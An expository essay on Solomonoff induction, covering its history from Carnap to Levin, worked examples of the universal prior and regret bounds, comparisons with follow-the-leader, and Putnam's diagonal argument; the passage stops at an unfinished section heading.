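# What ideal theories of inductive reasoning such as Solomonoff induction say

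## What is Solomonoff induction, and why might it be empty?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) first outlined in 1960. In the theory, a forecaster assigns probabilities to the next symbol in a sequence by combining the predictions of every possible computer program. Shorter programs get more weight, as do programs that have better matched the sequence so far. No computer can carry out this calculation, so advocates treat the theory as an ideal for judging methods that people can run. Critics answer that people cannot use this ideal to choose among methods, because it includes all of them.

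### Predicting a sequence

The computer scientists Li and Vitányi describe inductive reasoning as re-assigning a probability to a law or a proposition. Solomonoff's theory deals with a very simple case. A source reveals 0s and 1s one at a time, and before each symbol the forecaster states how probable a 1 is. A *predictor* is a rule that gives this probability for any string of symbols seen so far. An old example is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability of another 1 after m 1s and n 0s as (m + 1)/(m + n + 2). After four 1s and one 0, this is 5/7.

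The restriction to strings of symbols excludes less than one might expect. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that one can rephrase classification, regression and other learning problems as sequence prediction. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue between a sceptic, Ashley, and an enthusiast, Blaine, goes further and treats a person's whole sensory history as one long string. The chance that Canada will invade the United States then becomes the chance that the string continues with the sight of a headline reporting the invasion.

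Multiplying the probabilities a predictor gives to each successive symbol in a string gives the probability of the whole string. For example, Laplace's rule gives 00 a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and 01 a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and these add up to the 1/2 it gives to a first symbol of 0. An assignment of probabilities to all finite strings that adds up in this way is a *measure*. A measure is computable if a program can calculate its values to any desired accuracy.

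A forecaster who does not know which measure is right can start by giving a weight to each of several candidates. These starting weights are the *prior*. After each symbol, she multiplies each measure's weight by the probability that measure gave to the symbol, then rescales the weights so they again add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and the new weights are the *posterior*. The weighted average of the measures is a *mixture*, which can itself be used to predict.

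Bayes' rule specifies how to update the weights but not what the initial weights, or prior, should be. In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher of science Sterkenburg (2026) describes what he calls the Bayesian establishment view, which holds that rationality requires coherent beliefs and updating by Bayes' rule but doesn't constrain the prior. On this view, every prior expresses assumptions that suit only some circumstances and can't be justified absolutely. Solomonoff proposed a prior that was meant to suit all circumstances.

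### From Carnap to Solomonoff and Levin

Solomonoff started from the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a logic of induction, a rule for calculating the probability of a prediction from data, much as deductive logic derives a conclusion from premises. Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago from 1946 to 1950 and discussed inductive inference with Carnap, who taught there. In *Notes on Scientific Method*, Solomonoff called his own method "essentially that of Rudolf Carnap". Carnap represented each possible universe as a long string of symbols, postulated a function that assigned a probability to every string, and made predictions by computing how probable different continuations of a string were.

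Carnap began with a very simple function that could handle only the regularities of a Bernoulli sequence, in which each symbol has a fixed chance of appearing, whatever came before. Laplace's rule has the same limitation. It considers only how many 0s and 1s have occurred, so however long the sequence 010101… continues, the rule never gives the symbol that actually comes next a probability above one half. Solomonoff wanted a function that could handle "any describable regularity".

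Here, a description is a computer program. In 1936 Alan Turing gave a mathematical model of mechanical calculation, the Turing machine. A single *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other when given a code for it. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) recounts an exchange about this at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy had suggested that we could state every mathematical problem in the form "find an input from which this machine computes that output". Solomonoff offered continuing a given sequence as a counterexample. The conversation ended with McCarthy wondering whether, if we found a machine that produced the sequence so far and kept going, we wouldn't think its continuation a reasonable guess.

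In a 1960 report that cited only Carnap's book, Solomonoff gave a string the prior probability 2⁻ⁿ if its shortest binary description has n digits. But the strings of any one length already have a total weight of 1, and there are infinitely many lengths, so the weights add up to infinity. Solomonoff added a damping factor to make the sum finite. In the abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he mentions four models, leaves it uncertain whether the first is equivalent to the others, and concedes that "few rigorous results are presented".

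Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, made the theory rigorous around 1970. According to Gács and Vitányi, he found Solomonoff's informal presentation hard to understand and reached the theory's central object in his own way, by studying complexity and randomness. Researchers now use Levin's definition.

### The sum over programs

Take a machine that reads a stream of binary input and, as it goes, prints output that it can never take back. Feed it with the tosses of a fair coin. The probability that the output begins with a string x is

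M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that make the machine print x.

A "program" here is a stretch of input just long enough to produce x, so no program in the sum is the beginning of another. A program of length n gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ because that is the chance of getting those n bits from n fair coin tosses. Given x, the next symbol is b with probability M(xb)/M(x).

A toy machine with four instructions is enough to show the arithmetic.

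| Input begins with | What the machine does | Chance of tossing this |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | copies the rest of its input to the output | 1/2 |
| 10 | prints 010101… forever | 1/4 |
| 110 | prints 000000… forever | 1/8 |
| 111 | runs forever and prints nothing | 1/8 |

Suppose the data so far are 0101. Two programs print this string: the five-bit program 00101, which copies it out, and the two-bit program 10. So M(0101) = 1/32 + 1/4 = 9/32. To print 01010, the copying program needs a sixth bit but the program 10 needs no more, so M(01010) = 1/64 + 1/4 = 17/64. Dividing the second sum by the first gives a probability of 17/18, or about 94 per cent, that the next symbol is 0.

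Bayes' rule gives the same figure. Inputs that begin with 0 make the machine print coin tosses unchanged, so together they form the hypothesis of a fair coin, with a prior weight of 1/2. The alternating hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/4. The all-zeros program is ruled out by the second symbol. The sequence 0101 has a probability of 1/16 under the coin hypothesis and 1 under the alternating hypothesis, so the posterior odds are 8 to 1 for the alternating hypothesis. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is therefore 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18.

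The toy machine's probabilities don't add up to 1. Before any data arrive, it gives an opening 0 the probability 5/8 and an opening 1 the probability 1/4. The missing 1/8 belongs to the inputs on which the machine prints nothing. Probabilities that can fall short in this way, because a program can stop producing output, form a *semimeasure*. Solomonoff never liked this feature of Levin's version, and he long argued on technical grounds for rescaling the probabilities to restore the missing part.

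The *Solomonoff prior* is M for a universal machine instead of a toy one, so the sum runs over every possible program. The universal machine used to measure program lengths is called the *reference machine*. Choosing one is in effect choosing a programming language, and different choices give different values of M. The largest term in the sum for x comes from the shortest program that prints x. The length of that program is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of x, apart from some technical variants of the definition.

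A universal machine can imitate the toy machine after reading some fixed code for it. If the code is 100 bits long, the universal machine gives every string at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the toy machine gives it. This property is called *domination*, and it holds for every other machine too, with a constant that depends on the machine. As in the example, the universal machine's probabilities can be written in a second way. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that universal machines fed with coin tosses yield exactly the mixtures, under computable weights, of all *semicomputable* semimeasures, which are those whose values a program can approach from below.

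### The claim for the theory

Advocates have made strong claims for this prior. Rathmanner and Hutter write that, through Solomonoff, one can argue that "the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is solved". Their table comparing induction with deduction matches Bayes' rule to modus ponens and Solomonoff's probability to Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the axioms in which one can formulate all of mathematics. Li and Vitányi wrote in their 2019 textbook that the approach "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues, in a 2024 machine-learning paper that Sterkenburg also quotes, held that it "arguably solved" the problem. All of them hedge, but they still claim far more than the establishment view allows. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, whom Sterkenburg (2018) cites in *Universal Prediction*, described the old ideal of induction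 as an objective and rationally compelling rule for extrapolating from data. He said that no such rule exists, whereas the advocates' claims imply that Solomonoff wrote one down.

### The complaint that it is empty

The advocates' main evidence is a theorem that, on any sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any given program in it by at most a fixed amount. The proof requires only that the program be in the mixture, and every program is. According to the definition on LessWrong, a discussion site, the distribution contains an exact copy of the reader, so the bound applies to the reader too. In the Arbital dialogue, Blaine makes the same point using the mathematician Terence Tao as the example.

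If the guarantee holds because Tao is in the mixture, then Tao does the predicting, and the theory contributes only the instruction to let him. Ashley raises this objection when Blaine assures her that the mixture contains a copy of her, thinking whatever she is thinking now. "That's inside the system", she answers. Similarly, natural selection produced human beings, but population genetics does not explain how intelligence works. Blaine concedes that Solomonoff induction may be something that bootstraps to good reasoning rather than the whole of good reasoning.

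This argument can be taken further than Ashley takes it. The mixture contains a program that predicts that patterns will continue, and also one that swaps those probabilities and predicts that every pattern will break. Every computable predictor has a computable opposite, so being in the mixture is no reason to trust a predictor. The mixture favours one member over another by its weight, which depends on the member's record and its length. Anyone would have consulted the record anyway, and the length depends on a choice of programming language that the theory leaves open. Apart from these, the critic says, the theory contains nothing that a person could learn from. Sterkenburg comes close to this view in considering the theory as methodology. He finds that the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than telling people to include as many hypotheses as possible in their prior.

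However, the objection relies on an ambiguity between including a method and permitting it. The toy mixture includes a fair coin and a program that prints only zeros, but after 0101 its prediction is 17/18, which differs from both of theirs. Once someone fixes the reference machine, the theory gives each string one probability and excludes all others. So the critic must be making the narrower claim that everything the theory excludes is excluded for reasons that were obvious without it or that come from arbitrary choices. Settling that claim requires a way to tell a principle with content from one without.

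### Three tests of content

A principle of prediction has content if some predictor would violate it. "Predict well, if you can" is empty because every predictor complies with it. A predictor that is certain of the next symbol violates "Never give any symbol a probability of zero," so that principle has content. A principle with content can still be wrong, since it may exclude things it ought to allow. What a principle excludes depends a good deal on whether we consider infinite sequences, the data we have, or what a limited reasoner can do with either.

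One question is whether the principle rules out any behaviour over an infinite run of data. Sterkenburg distinguishes two long-run standards. A predictor is *universally reliable* if its probabilities converge to the right ones whenever the data come from a computable source. It is *universally optimal* if, whatever the data, it does about as well as every possible prediction method. Laplace's rule fails both standards on the sequence 010101…. Solomonoff's predictor is reliable even when the pattern is less obvious. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence with the binary digits of π in its even-numbered places and random bits in its odd-numbered places. The predictor's probabilities approach certainty for the digits of π and one half for the random bits.

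We only ever have finite data, and a predictor's convergence implies nothing about its forecasts over any finite stretch. A predictor that converges would still converge if its first million forecasts were replaced with nonsense. So we can also ask whether the principle rules out any probability for the next symbol, given a particular string. A principle can pass this test and fail in the limit. For example, "give no symbol a probability above 0.9 during the first ten rounds" constrains early forecasts but no later ones. For the Solomonoff prior, the answer depends on the reference machine. If the toy machine had needed a twenty-bit program to print 010101…, the same data 0101 would have left the probability of the next symbol almost exactly at one half, and the alternating hypothesis would have become as probable as the coin hypothesis only after nineteen symbols.

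Guiding a reasoner with limited resources is harder, because she must be able to notice and correct any violation. The sum is incomputable, but Solomonoff maintained in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that this "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction", since one can approximate it. Sterkenburg points out, however, that for any method a computer can run, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computing time so that the method counts as an approximation to the ideal. So unless something else fixes the machine, the advice to approximate the ideal rules out nothing that anyone could do.

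Blaine answers with an analogy to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the whole tree of moves and replies. Nobody could build such a computer, and it took 47 years and many more ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion. In the meantime, Shannon's ideal still ruled out some programs. If a program ignored the opponent's replies, a programmer could see that it departed from the ideal and fix it. Solomonoff's sum can guide people in the same way only if they can use it to find a comparable fault in a practical method of prediction.

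## Does it say more than "follow the best predictor"?

Solomonoff induction predicts with a mixture of predictors, which is different from copying whichever predictor has the best record so far. On some data, copying does far worse than the mixture. The critic's paraphrase of Solomonoff induction, "do as well as the best one", sounds like a recommendation to copy. The difference between the two methods comes from the theorem that advocates cite, which has a short proof.

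### The regret bound

The theorem assumes that forecasts are scored by *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 0 bits if the predictor gave the symbol probability 1, 1 bit for probability 1/2, about 3.3 bits for probability 1/10, and infinite for probability 0. The *regret* of one predictor against another is its total loss minus the other's total loss on the same sequence.

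The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a predictor's losses on the successive symbols of a string x add up to minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to all of x. Predictor i, with measure μᵢ, has total loss −log μᵢ(x), and the mixture ξ has total loss −log ξ(x).

The mixture's probability for x is a weighted sum:

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + …

Here w(i) is the starting weight of predictor i. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, and ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x). This is domination again. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

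−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μᵢ(x) − log w(i).

The mixture's regret against predictor i is at most −log₂ w(i), where w(i) is that predictor's starting weight. For example, the regret is at most 2 bits against a predictor with a starting weight of 1/4, and at most 10 bits against one with a starting weight of 1/1024.

The proof makes no assumption about where x came from, so it holds even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method picked every symbol. The forecaster also doesn't have to believe that one of her measures generates the data, so Sterkenburg redescribes the measures as a pool of competing predictors. In his example, every predictor in the pool treats the symbols as independent tosses of some biased coin. If each symbol actually depends on the one before, all of these predictors are wrong about the source. One of them may still forecast quite well, and then the mixture will too.

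A fixed bound is also a strong one. With a bound of 10 bits, the forecaster's average excess loss relative to her rival is at most a hundredth of a bit per symbol after a thousand symbols, and a hundred-thousandth after a million. If regret instead grew in proportion to the number of symbols, her average excess loss would never shrink.

### Three predictors and a run of 1s

Suppose the pool has three predictors. Predictor A always gives 1 a probability of 0.9. Predictor B gives a probability of 0.9 to the opposite of the last symbol. For the first symbol, it gives 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each. Predictor C always gives both symbols a probability of 0.5. The starting weights of A, B and C are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the data are 1111.

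| Symbol | Weight of A before it | Weight of B before it | Weight of C before it | Mixture's probability of a 1 | Total regret against A after it, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 2nd | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 1.25 |
| 3rd | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 1.57 |
| 4th | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 1.75 |
| 5th | 0.84 | under 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.84 | – |

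A gives the string 1111 the probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. B gives it 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.0005, and C gives it 1/16. The mixture's probability is the weighted sum of these, about 0.195. Its total loss is 2.36 bits and A's is 0.61, so the regret is 1.75 bits, within the bound of 2. If the 1s continue, the regret approaches 2 bits but never reaches it.

In the second row, the probability of a 1 falls even though a 1 has appeared. A has gained weight by then, but B still has a fifth of the total and now assigns a probability of 0.9 to a 0.

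Other members do best on other data. If the string is 0101, B is the best predictor, and the mixture's regret against it is 1.55 bits, within the bound of 2. If the string is 0011, the coin is best, and the regret is 0.86 bits, within the bound of 1. The forecaster uses the same weights and rule each time, and she doesn't need to know in advance which member will do best.

This already gives the theory some content, because it rules out some behaviour on finite data. To satisfy the bound against A, a forecaster must give 1111 a probability of at least 1/4 × 0.656, or 0.164. Someone who answers "one half" every time gives it only 0.0625, which violates the bound after four symbols. However, the bound alone doesn't single out the mixture, since the mixture's 0.195 is more than the bound requires and other predictors satisfy it too.

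### When the data come from a member of the pool

The regret bound compares the forecaster with her rivals but doesn't show whether her probabilities are right. To show that they are, even in the long run, we have to assume that the data come from some measure μ in the mixture. The mixture's probabilities for the next symbol then converge to μ's, except on a set of sequences that has probability zero under μ. Statisticians call this *Bayesian consistency*.

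Sterkenburg derives it from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. The theorem requires that every event with a positive probability under μ also has a positive probability under the forecaster's measure, which domination guarantees. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the forecaster's probabilities converge for claims about the whole infinite future as well as for the next symbol. If μ gives probability 1 to the claim that all ravens are black, the mixture's probability for the claim tends to 1 as observations accumulate, although no finite number of black ravens entails it.

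The regret bound helps explain why. If the data come from μ, no predictor has a lower expected log loss than μ. So in each round the mixture's expected regret against μ is at least zero, and it is above zero whenever the two disagree. These expected regrets add up to at most −log w(μ), however long the sequence, so they must approach zero, and the disagreement must too.

Suppose the source is a program that prints one fixed sequence, and in each round the forecaster predicts the symbol to which the mixture gives the higher probability. Leike observes that whenever the forecaster is wrong, the mixture gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the whole sequence so far at least halves. That probability starts no higher than 1 and never falls below the program's weight w, because the program gives the true sequence probability 1. The forecaster therefore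 makes at most −log₂ w errors. If the program's weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, she makes at most 100 errors over an infinite run.

The argument doesn't limit when the errors happen. They could all come in the first hundred symbols or be a million symbols apart. Leike also notes that the Solomonoff prior's probability for the correct symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

Even someone who knows a random source makes errors in predicting it, so the relevant number is how many more errors the mixture's user makes. Suppose a source has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a person who knew it would make 10,000 errors on average by some point. By one of Leike's bounds, the mixture's user would make at most about 2,500 more on average. This worst case arises only with sources whose probabilities are close to one half. If the source always gives one of the two symbols a probability of at least 0.9,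 another of his theorems limits the expected number of extra errors to about 173, however long the run lasts.

### Following the leader

Computer scientists call the copying method *follow-the-leader*. It beats the mixture on 1111. Suppose the follower uses the coin for the first symbol, when no predictor has a record yet. After that, A leads, so the follower gives each 1 a probability of 0.9. Her total loss is 1.46 bits, compared with 2.36 for the mixture.

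Follow-the-leader works well on data like these. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) shows that if losses range from 0 to 1, the method's regret is at most the number of times that one predictor overtakes another for the lead. That number is almost certain to be finite when the losses in different rounds are independent draws from a fixed distribution and one predictor is better on average than the rest. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) calls follow-the-leader optimal for independent draws of this kind.

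Suppose one predictor always says 0 and another always says 1. The follower copies whichever has made fewer errors so far, choosing 0 when they are tied, and an opponent makes each symbol the opposite of what she says. She starts with 0, so the first symbol is 1. The predictor of 1s now leads, so she says 1 and the opponent picks 0. The predictors are tied again and the cycle repeats. After 100 symbols of 101010…, the follower has made 100 errors and each predictor has made 50, so she would have done better to ignore the data and stick with either predictor.

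Breaking ties differently wouldn't help the follower. De Rooij and colleagues give a version in which one predictor loses half a point in the first round, so the two never tie again, and the follower's regret is still about half the number of rounds. Hartline proves that every deterministic rule for choosing one option per round has the same weakness. The opponent lets the chosen option earn 0 and every other option earn 1, so the rule earns nothing. But with two or more options, the rule must pick at least one of them no more than half the time, and sticking to that option would have earned at least half a point per round on average. The weakness comes from committing fully to one option, so a forecaster can avoid it by randomising or by spreading her probabilities.

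The mixture spreads its weight across the predictors instead of following the current leader. Suppose one predictor always gives 1 a probability of 0.9, the other always gives 0 a probability of 0.9, and each starts with a weight of 1/2. Neither is certain, because a certain predictor would drop out of the mixture at its first error. On 101010…, the mixture gives the first 1 a probability of 0.5. The weight on the predictor of 1s then rises to 0.9, so the mixture gives the following 0 a probability of only 0.18. The mixture gives the pair a probability of 0.09, as does each predictor, and the weights are equal again. After 100 symbols, the mixture's regret relative to either predictor is zero. A follower who copies the leader's probabilities, with ties broken against her, gives every symbol 0.1, and her regret is about 158 bits.

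The mixture does not capture the alternation, though. It loses about 1.7 bits per symbol, as do both of its members, while a fair coin would lose only one. The guarantee only compares the mixture with the members of its pool, and this pool has no member like B. The hedge also works only if the forecaster states probabilities. If she had to name one symbol, she would say 1 just before every 0, because the mixture gives a 1 the probability 0.82 at those points.

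One formula covers both methods. In the version that de Rooij and colleagues use, a predictor's weight after some data is proportional to

starting weight × 2^(−η × total loss in bits),

where η is a number called the *learning rate*. Under log loss, 2^(−total loss) is simply the probability that the predictor gave to the data, so η = 1 gives Bayes' rule. As η grows without limit, all the weight goes to the leader. In the three-predictor example, the odds of A against C after 1111 are about 5 to 1 at a learning rate of 1, 55 to 1 at a rate of 2 and 64,000 to 1 at a rate of 5. So Solomonoff's theory and "follow the best so far" disagree about how fast a good record should earn trust.

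The regret bound is also a reason for choosing η = 1. The usual arguments for Bayes' rule treat it as a condition on rational belief, and Sterkenburg doubts that those arguments still apply once the weights no longer express beliefs about the source. He suggests that the bound can justify the rule instead, at least under log loss. Other scoring methods need other update rules, and with bounded losses the guarantees take a different form.

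A critic could improve the copying method by penalizing complicated predictors. This is roughly the *minimum description length* principle, which selects the measure with the smallest sum of total loss and a penalty for complexity. Leike cites a proof by Marcus Hutter that the selected measures also converge to the truth if the source is in the pool. Bayesian consistency is therefore no reason to prefer hedging to following this kind of leader. The case for hedging rests on the losses before the predictions converge. In the toy machine, the fair coin had a weight of 1/2 and the all-zeros program a weight of 1/8. After 000, the all-zeros program leads despite its lower initial weight, so the follower is certain of another 0 and suffers an infinite loss if a 1 comes. The mixture gives that 1 a probability of 1/6, so it loses 2.6 bits.

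### What the bound leaves open

In 1964 Solomonoff suggested that on a very long sequence, his method would give almost all the weight to "the single 'best'" method of prediction. If so, the mixture would converge on every sequence where some member of the pool does. This happens in the example with A, B and C if the 1s go on forever, but not in general.

Suppose the data are an endless run of 1s and the pool contains two predictors with equal starting weight. One is Laplace's rule, which gives a 1 the probability t/(t + 1) in round t, and so converges to certainty. The other, D, predicts a 1 with certainty except in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives a 1 a probability of only 1/2. Just before round t, Laplace's rule has given the data so far a total probability of 1/t. If t is a power of 2, D has given them 2/t. D therefore has two thirds of the weight in every round where it predicts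 badly, and the mixture's probability of a 1 drops back to about 2/3 at every power of 2. Yet the mixture's total loss is always lower than that of Laplace's rule, because it gains more on Laplace's rule between those rounds than it loses in them, and a bound on total loss allows this.

Solomonoff's own mixture does converge on 111…, because some program prints that sequence. But Sterkenburg proves that for any universal machine, there is a second machine and a sequence on which the two machines' predictions never converge to each other, although each predictor is in the other's pool. His proof builds on a sequence that Hutter and Andrej Muchnik constructed. It passes every computable test of randomness, but some Solomonoff predictor fails to converge on it. Bayesian consistency allows such exceptions because together they have probability zero.

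The size of the constant matters more in practice. The starting weights add up to at most 1, so no more than 1,024 predictors can have a weight of 1/1024 or above, and only these come with a guarantee of 10 bits or better. In an infinite pool the constants grow without limit. If a rival with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ predicts a sequence perfectly, the bound allows the mixture to fall 1,000 bits behind it. A forecaster who always says "one half" falls behind by one bit per symbol, so for the first 1,000 symbols the guarantee against this rival is no better than that forecaster's result.

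No other method of prediction can avoid this regret. There are 2ⁿ strings of n symbols, and for each one there is a predictor that is certain of it from the start. Any forecaster's probabilities for these strings add up to at most 1, so she must give at least one of them 2⁻ⁿ or less. If that string occurs, her regret against the predictor that was certain of it is at least n bits. She can reduce her possible regret against one such predictor by giving it more weight, but only by taking weight from others. The regret bound holds for any starting weights, so it gives her no reason to favour some of these predictors over the rest.

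## Why consult only programs, and can the ideal be a program itself?

The regret bound holds for any pool of predictors that can be listed, so it doesn't justify restricting the pool to computer programs. The pool does have to be restricted somehow, because a forecaster can give positive weight only to as many predictors as fit on a list. The weights of any larger collection would add up to infinity. The set of all predictors is too large. For every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, it includes a predictor that assigns probability 1 to each symbol in turn, and no list can hold all of these sequences. Programs fit on a list, but so do many other collections, such as the coins whose bias is a fraction. Advocates of Solomonoff's theory therefore have to explain what is special about programs. They can appeal to a limit on the processes that produce data or on the people who predict them.

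### Limits on nature and limits on forecasters

On the *reliability reading*, each program in the mixture is a hypothesis about where the data come from. Bayesian consistency then guarantees that the forecasts converge to the right probabilities if the source is computable. Computable sources include random ones such as a fair coin, even though its tosses follow no rule. The guarantee does not cover a source that prints the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a universal machine fed with coin tosses eventually halts, because no program can print those digits.

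The assumption that such sources never occur is a claim about the physical world. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, similarly objects that computability concerns what we can calculate, and he sees little ground for making it a constraint on what can happen. He adds that decades of debate about computability in nature have produced no support for doing so.

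Schervish's concession that statisticians are limited also suggests a better defence. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following fixed rules. If that is right, every explicit method of prediction anyone could devise is a program. On the *optimality reading*, the programs in the mixture are these rival methods. The regret bound then guarantees that the mixture predicts about as well as any of them, whatever nature is like.

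Suppose that astronomers find an object that emits the digits of Chaitin's constant. Neither the mixture nor the astronomers can predict the digits, because they pass every computable test of randomness. Now suppose that two such objects take turns, so that each digit appears twice in a row. A simple program can give each new digit a probability of one half and its repeat a probability of one. This program is in the pool, so the mixture's total log loss never exceeds the program's by more than a fixed number of bits. The mixture therefore comes to predict the repeats, even though no program in the pool describes how the objects work.

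The guarantee is only relative to computable methods, so if they all predict badly, the mixture may too. The guarantee also offers nothing to someone who thinks human judgement goes beyond what a machine can calculate, since the pool might then lack the best human forecaster.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction in much the same way in the 1930s. He accepted that we can't show in advance that induction will succeed, because nature might be irregular, but argued that it will succeed if any method does. He proposed the straight rule, which projects the observed frequency of an event into the future and succeeds whenever that frequency approaches a limit. Sterkenburg ultimately finds this proposal unconvincing but thinks a mixture of all computable predictors has better prospects. For example, the mixture finds the pattern in 010101…, which the straight rule and Laplace's rule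 both miss.

The optimality reading also fits Solomonoff's hope in 1964 that, given a very large body of data, his model would be "at least as good as any other that may be proposed". On this reading, Bayesian consistency means that anyone who forecasts with a computable measure must be certain, by her own probabilities, that the mixture's forecasts will converge to hers.

### Effectiveness as the theory's content

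Sterkenburg's 2016 paper argues that the restriction to what programs can do, which he calls the assumption of *effectiveness*, characterizes Solomonoff's theory. He starts from the equivalence between universal machines and mixtures of semicomputable semimeasures, and compares it with a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. De Finetti considered predictors that ignore the order of the symbols, giving the same probability to any two strings with the same numbers of 0s and 1s. He showed that these predictors are exactly the mixtures of coins with fixed biases. Someone who ignores order therefore predicts as if she assumed a coin of unknown bias, whether or not she thinks in those terms. By the same reasoning, someone who predicts with a universal machine is assuming that some effective source fits the data.

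Carnap and the philosopher Hilary Putnam disagreed about whether to make an assumption this broad. Putnam gave the example of a law under which the objects at prime-numbered positions in a series are red. He argued that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so an adequate account of those methods must allow for it. Carnap replied that no physicist would take the law seriously. He would consider only "laws of finite span", in which the chance of a symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. Gaps between primes can be arbitrarily long, so a forecaster with Carnap's pool would keep being surprised by red objects. Solomonoff's pool contains a short program that tests whether a number is prime, so his mixture learns the law.

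Effectiveness thus distinguishes Solomonoff's theory from a serious rival. On the optimality reading, it also seems to exclude no method that a forecaster could use, since nobody can follow a method that isn't a program. In 2016 Sterkenburg was hopeful about this reading. He wrote that if every possible method is effective, then Solomonoff's predictor provably comes to predict as well as any other, and it represents "the best we can do". But the predictor can be the best we can do only if it is itself a possible method.

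### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam had already attacked that idea in 1963, in a critique of Carnap's inductive logic. He required a universal method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method based on a measure can meet both requirements.

The proof is a recipe for defeating any given computable predictor. It builds an infinite sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, it calculates the probability the predictor gives to the next symbol being 1, given the symbols so far. If this is above one half, the next symbol is 0, and otherwise it is 1. Against Laplace's rule, for example, the recipe produces 101010…. The rule starts at 1/2, so the first symbol is 1. It then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the second symbol is 0. This returns the rule to 1/2, and the pattern repeats.

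The predictor gave each symbol in the resulting sequence a probability of at most one half, so its forecasts never converge to certainty and it loses at least one bit per symbol. The recipe is itself a program, so the sequence is computable. Another program can therefore follow the recipe and predict every symbol with certainty. The original predictor's regret against this rival grows at least as fast as the number of symbols, which means that the predictor is neither universally reliable nor universally optimal. (If a program can only approximate the predictor's probabilities, we may be unable to tell whether one of them is exactly one half. But we can always find a symbol with a probability of at most 0.51, which is enough.)

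The mixture over all computable measures converges on every computable sequence, so it can't be computable, however much computing time is available. To calculate it, a program would need a list of all computable measures and nothing else, which no program can produce. Some programs give probabilities for many strings and then run forever on the next, and no general procedure can identify these programs.

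Putnam wrote that if Carnap's programme succeeded, "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)". He thought a different method met both of his requirements. Scientists propose hypotheses, and we rely on the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, we will eventually accept it and never drop it.

However, this method depends on the hypotheses proposed to it, and no program can propose every computable hypothesis. Kevin Kelly and colleagues asked why Putnam allowed his own method this outside supply of hypotheses but not Carnap's. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, finds the two approaches exactly on a par. For any computable pattern, each approach has a computable version that learns it, but no computable version of either learns every computable pattern.

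### How Levin avoided the argument

Putnam's recipe requires a predictor that always gives an answer. An older argument about functions on the whole numbers has a similar requirement. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that return a number for every input. We could then define a new function that takes n, finds the value of the nth function at n and adds 1. The new function is computable and always returns a number, yet it differs from every function on the list, so no program can produce such a list. The contradiction disappears if we also allow functions whose programs run forever on some inputs. If the nth function never returns a value at n, the new function doesn't either, so it may already be on the list. A program can list all of these *partial* functions by listing every program.

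Levin did the same for probabilities. A semimeasure is semicomputable if a program can compute lower bounds that rise towards its true values, even if we can never tell how close they are. The Solomonoff prior M is semicomputable. We can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−length) whenever one of them prints x. On the toy machine, the total for the string 0101 reaches 1/4 once the program 10 has printed it, and 9/32 once the copying program has too. On a universal machine, some programs are always still running, and we can't tell in general whether any of them will ever print x.

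Some probability is missing because the values meet only this weaker requirement. If the values added up to 1, the lower bounds would be enough to compute them. We could keep raising the bounds for all strings of length n until they totaled more than 0.99, and then no single bound could be more than 0.01 too low. A semimeasure's values don't have a known total, so we can't tell in this way how close the bounds are.

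The semicomputable semimeasures include the Solomonoff prior, which dominates all of them. Putnam's recipe can't produce a counterexample because it requires finding a symbol with a probability of at most one half, and rising lower bounds can show that a probability is above one half but never that it is below.

### Forecasts that are only limit-computable

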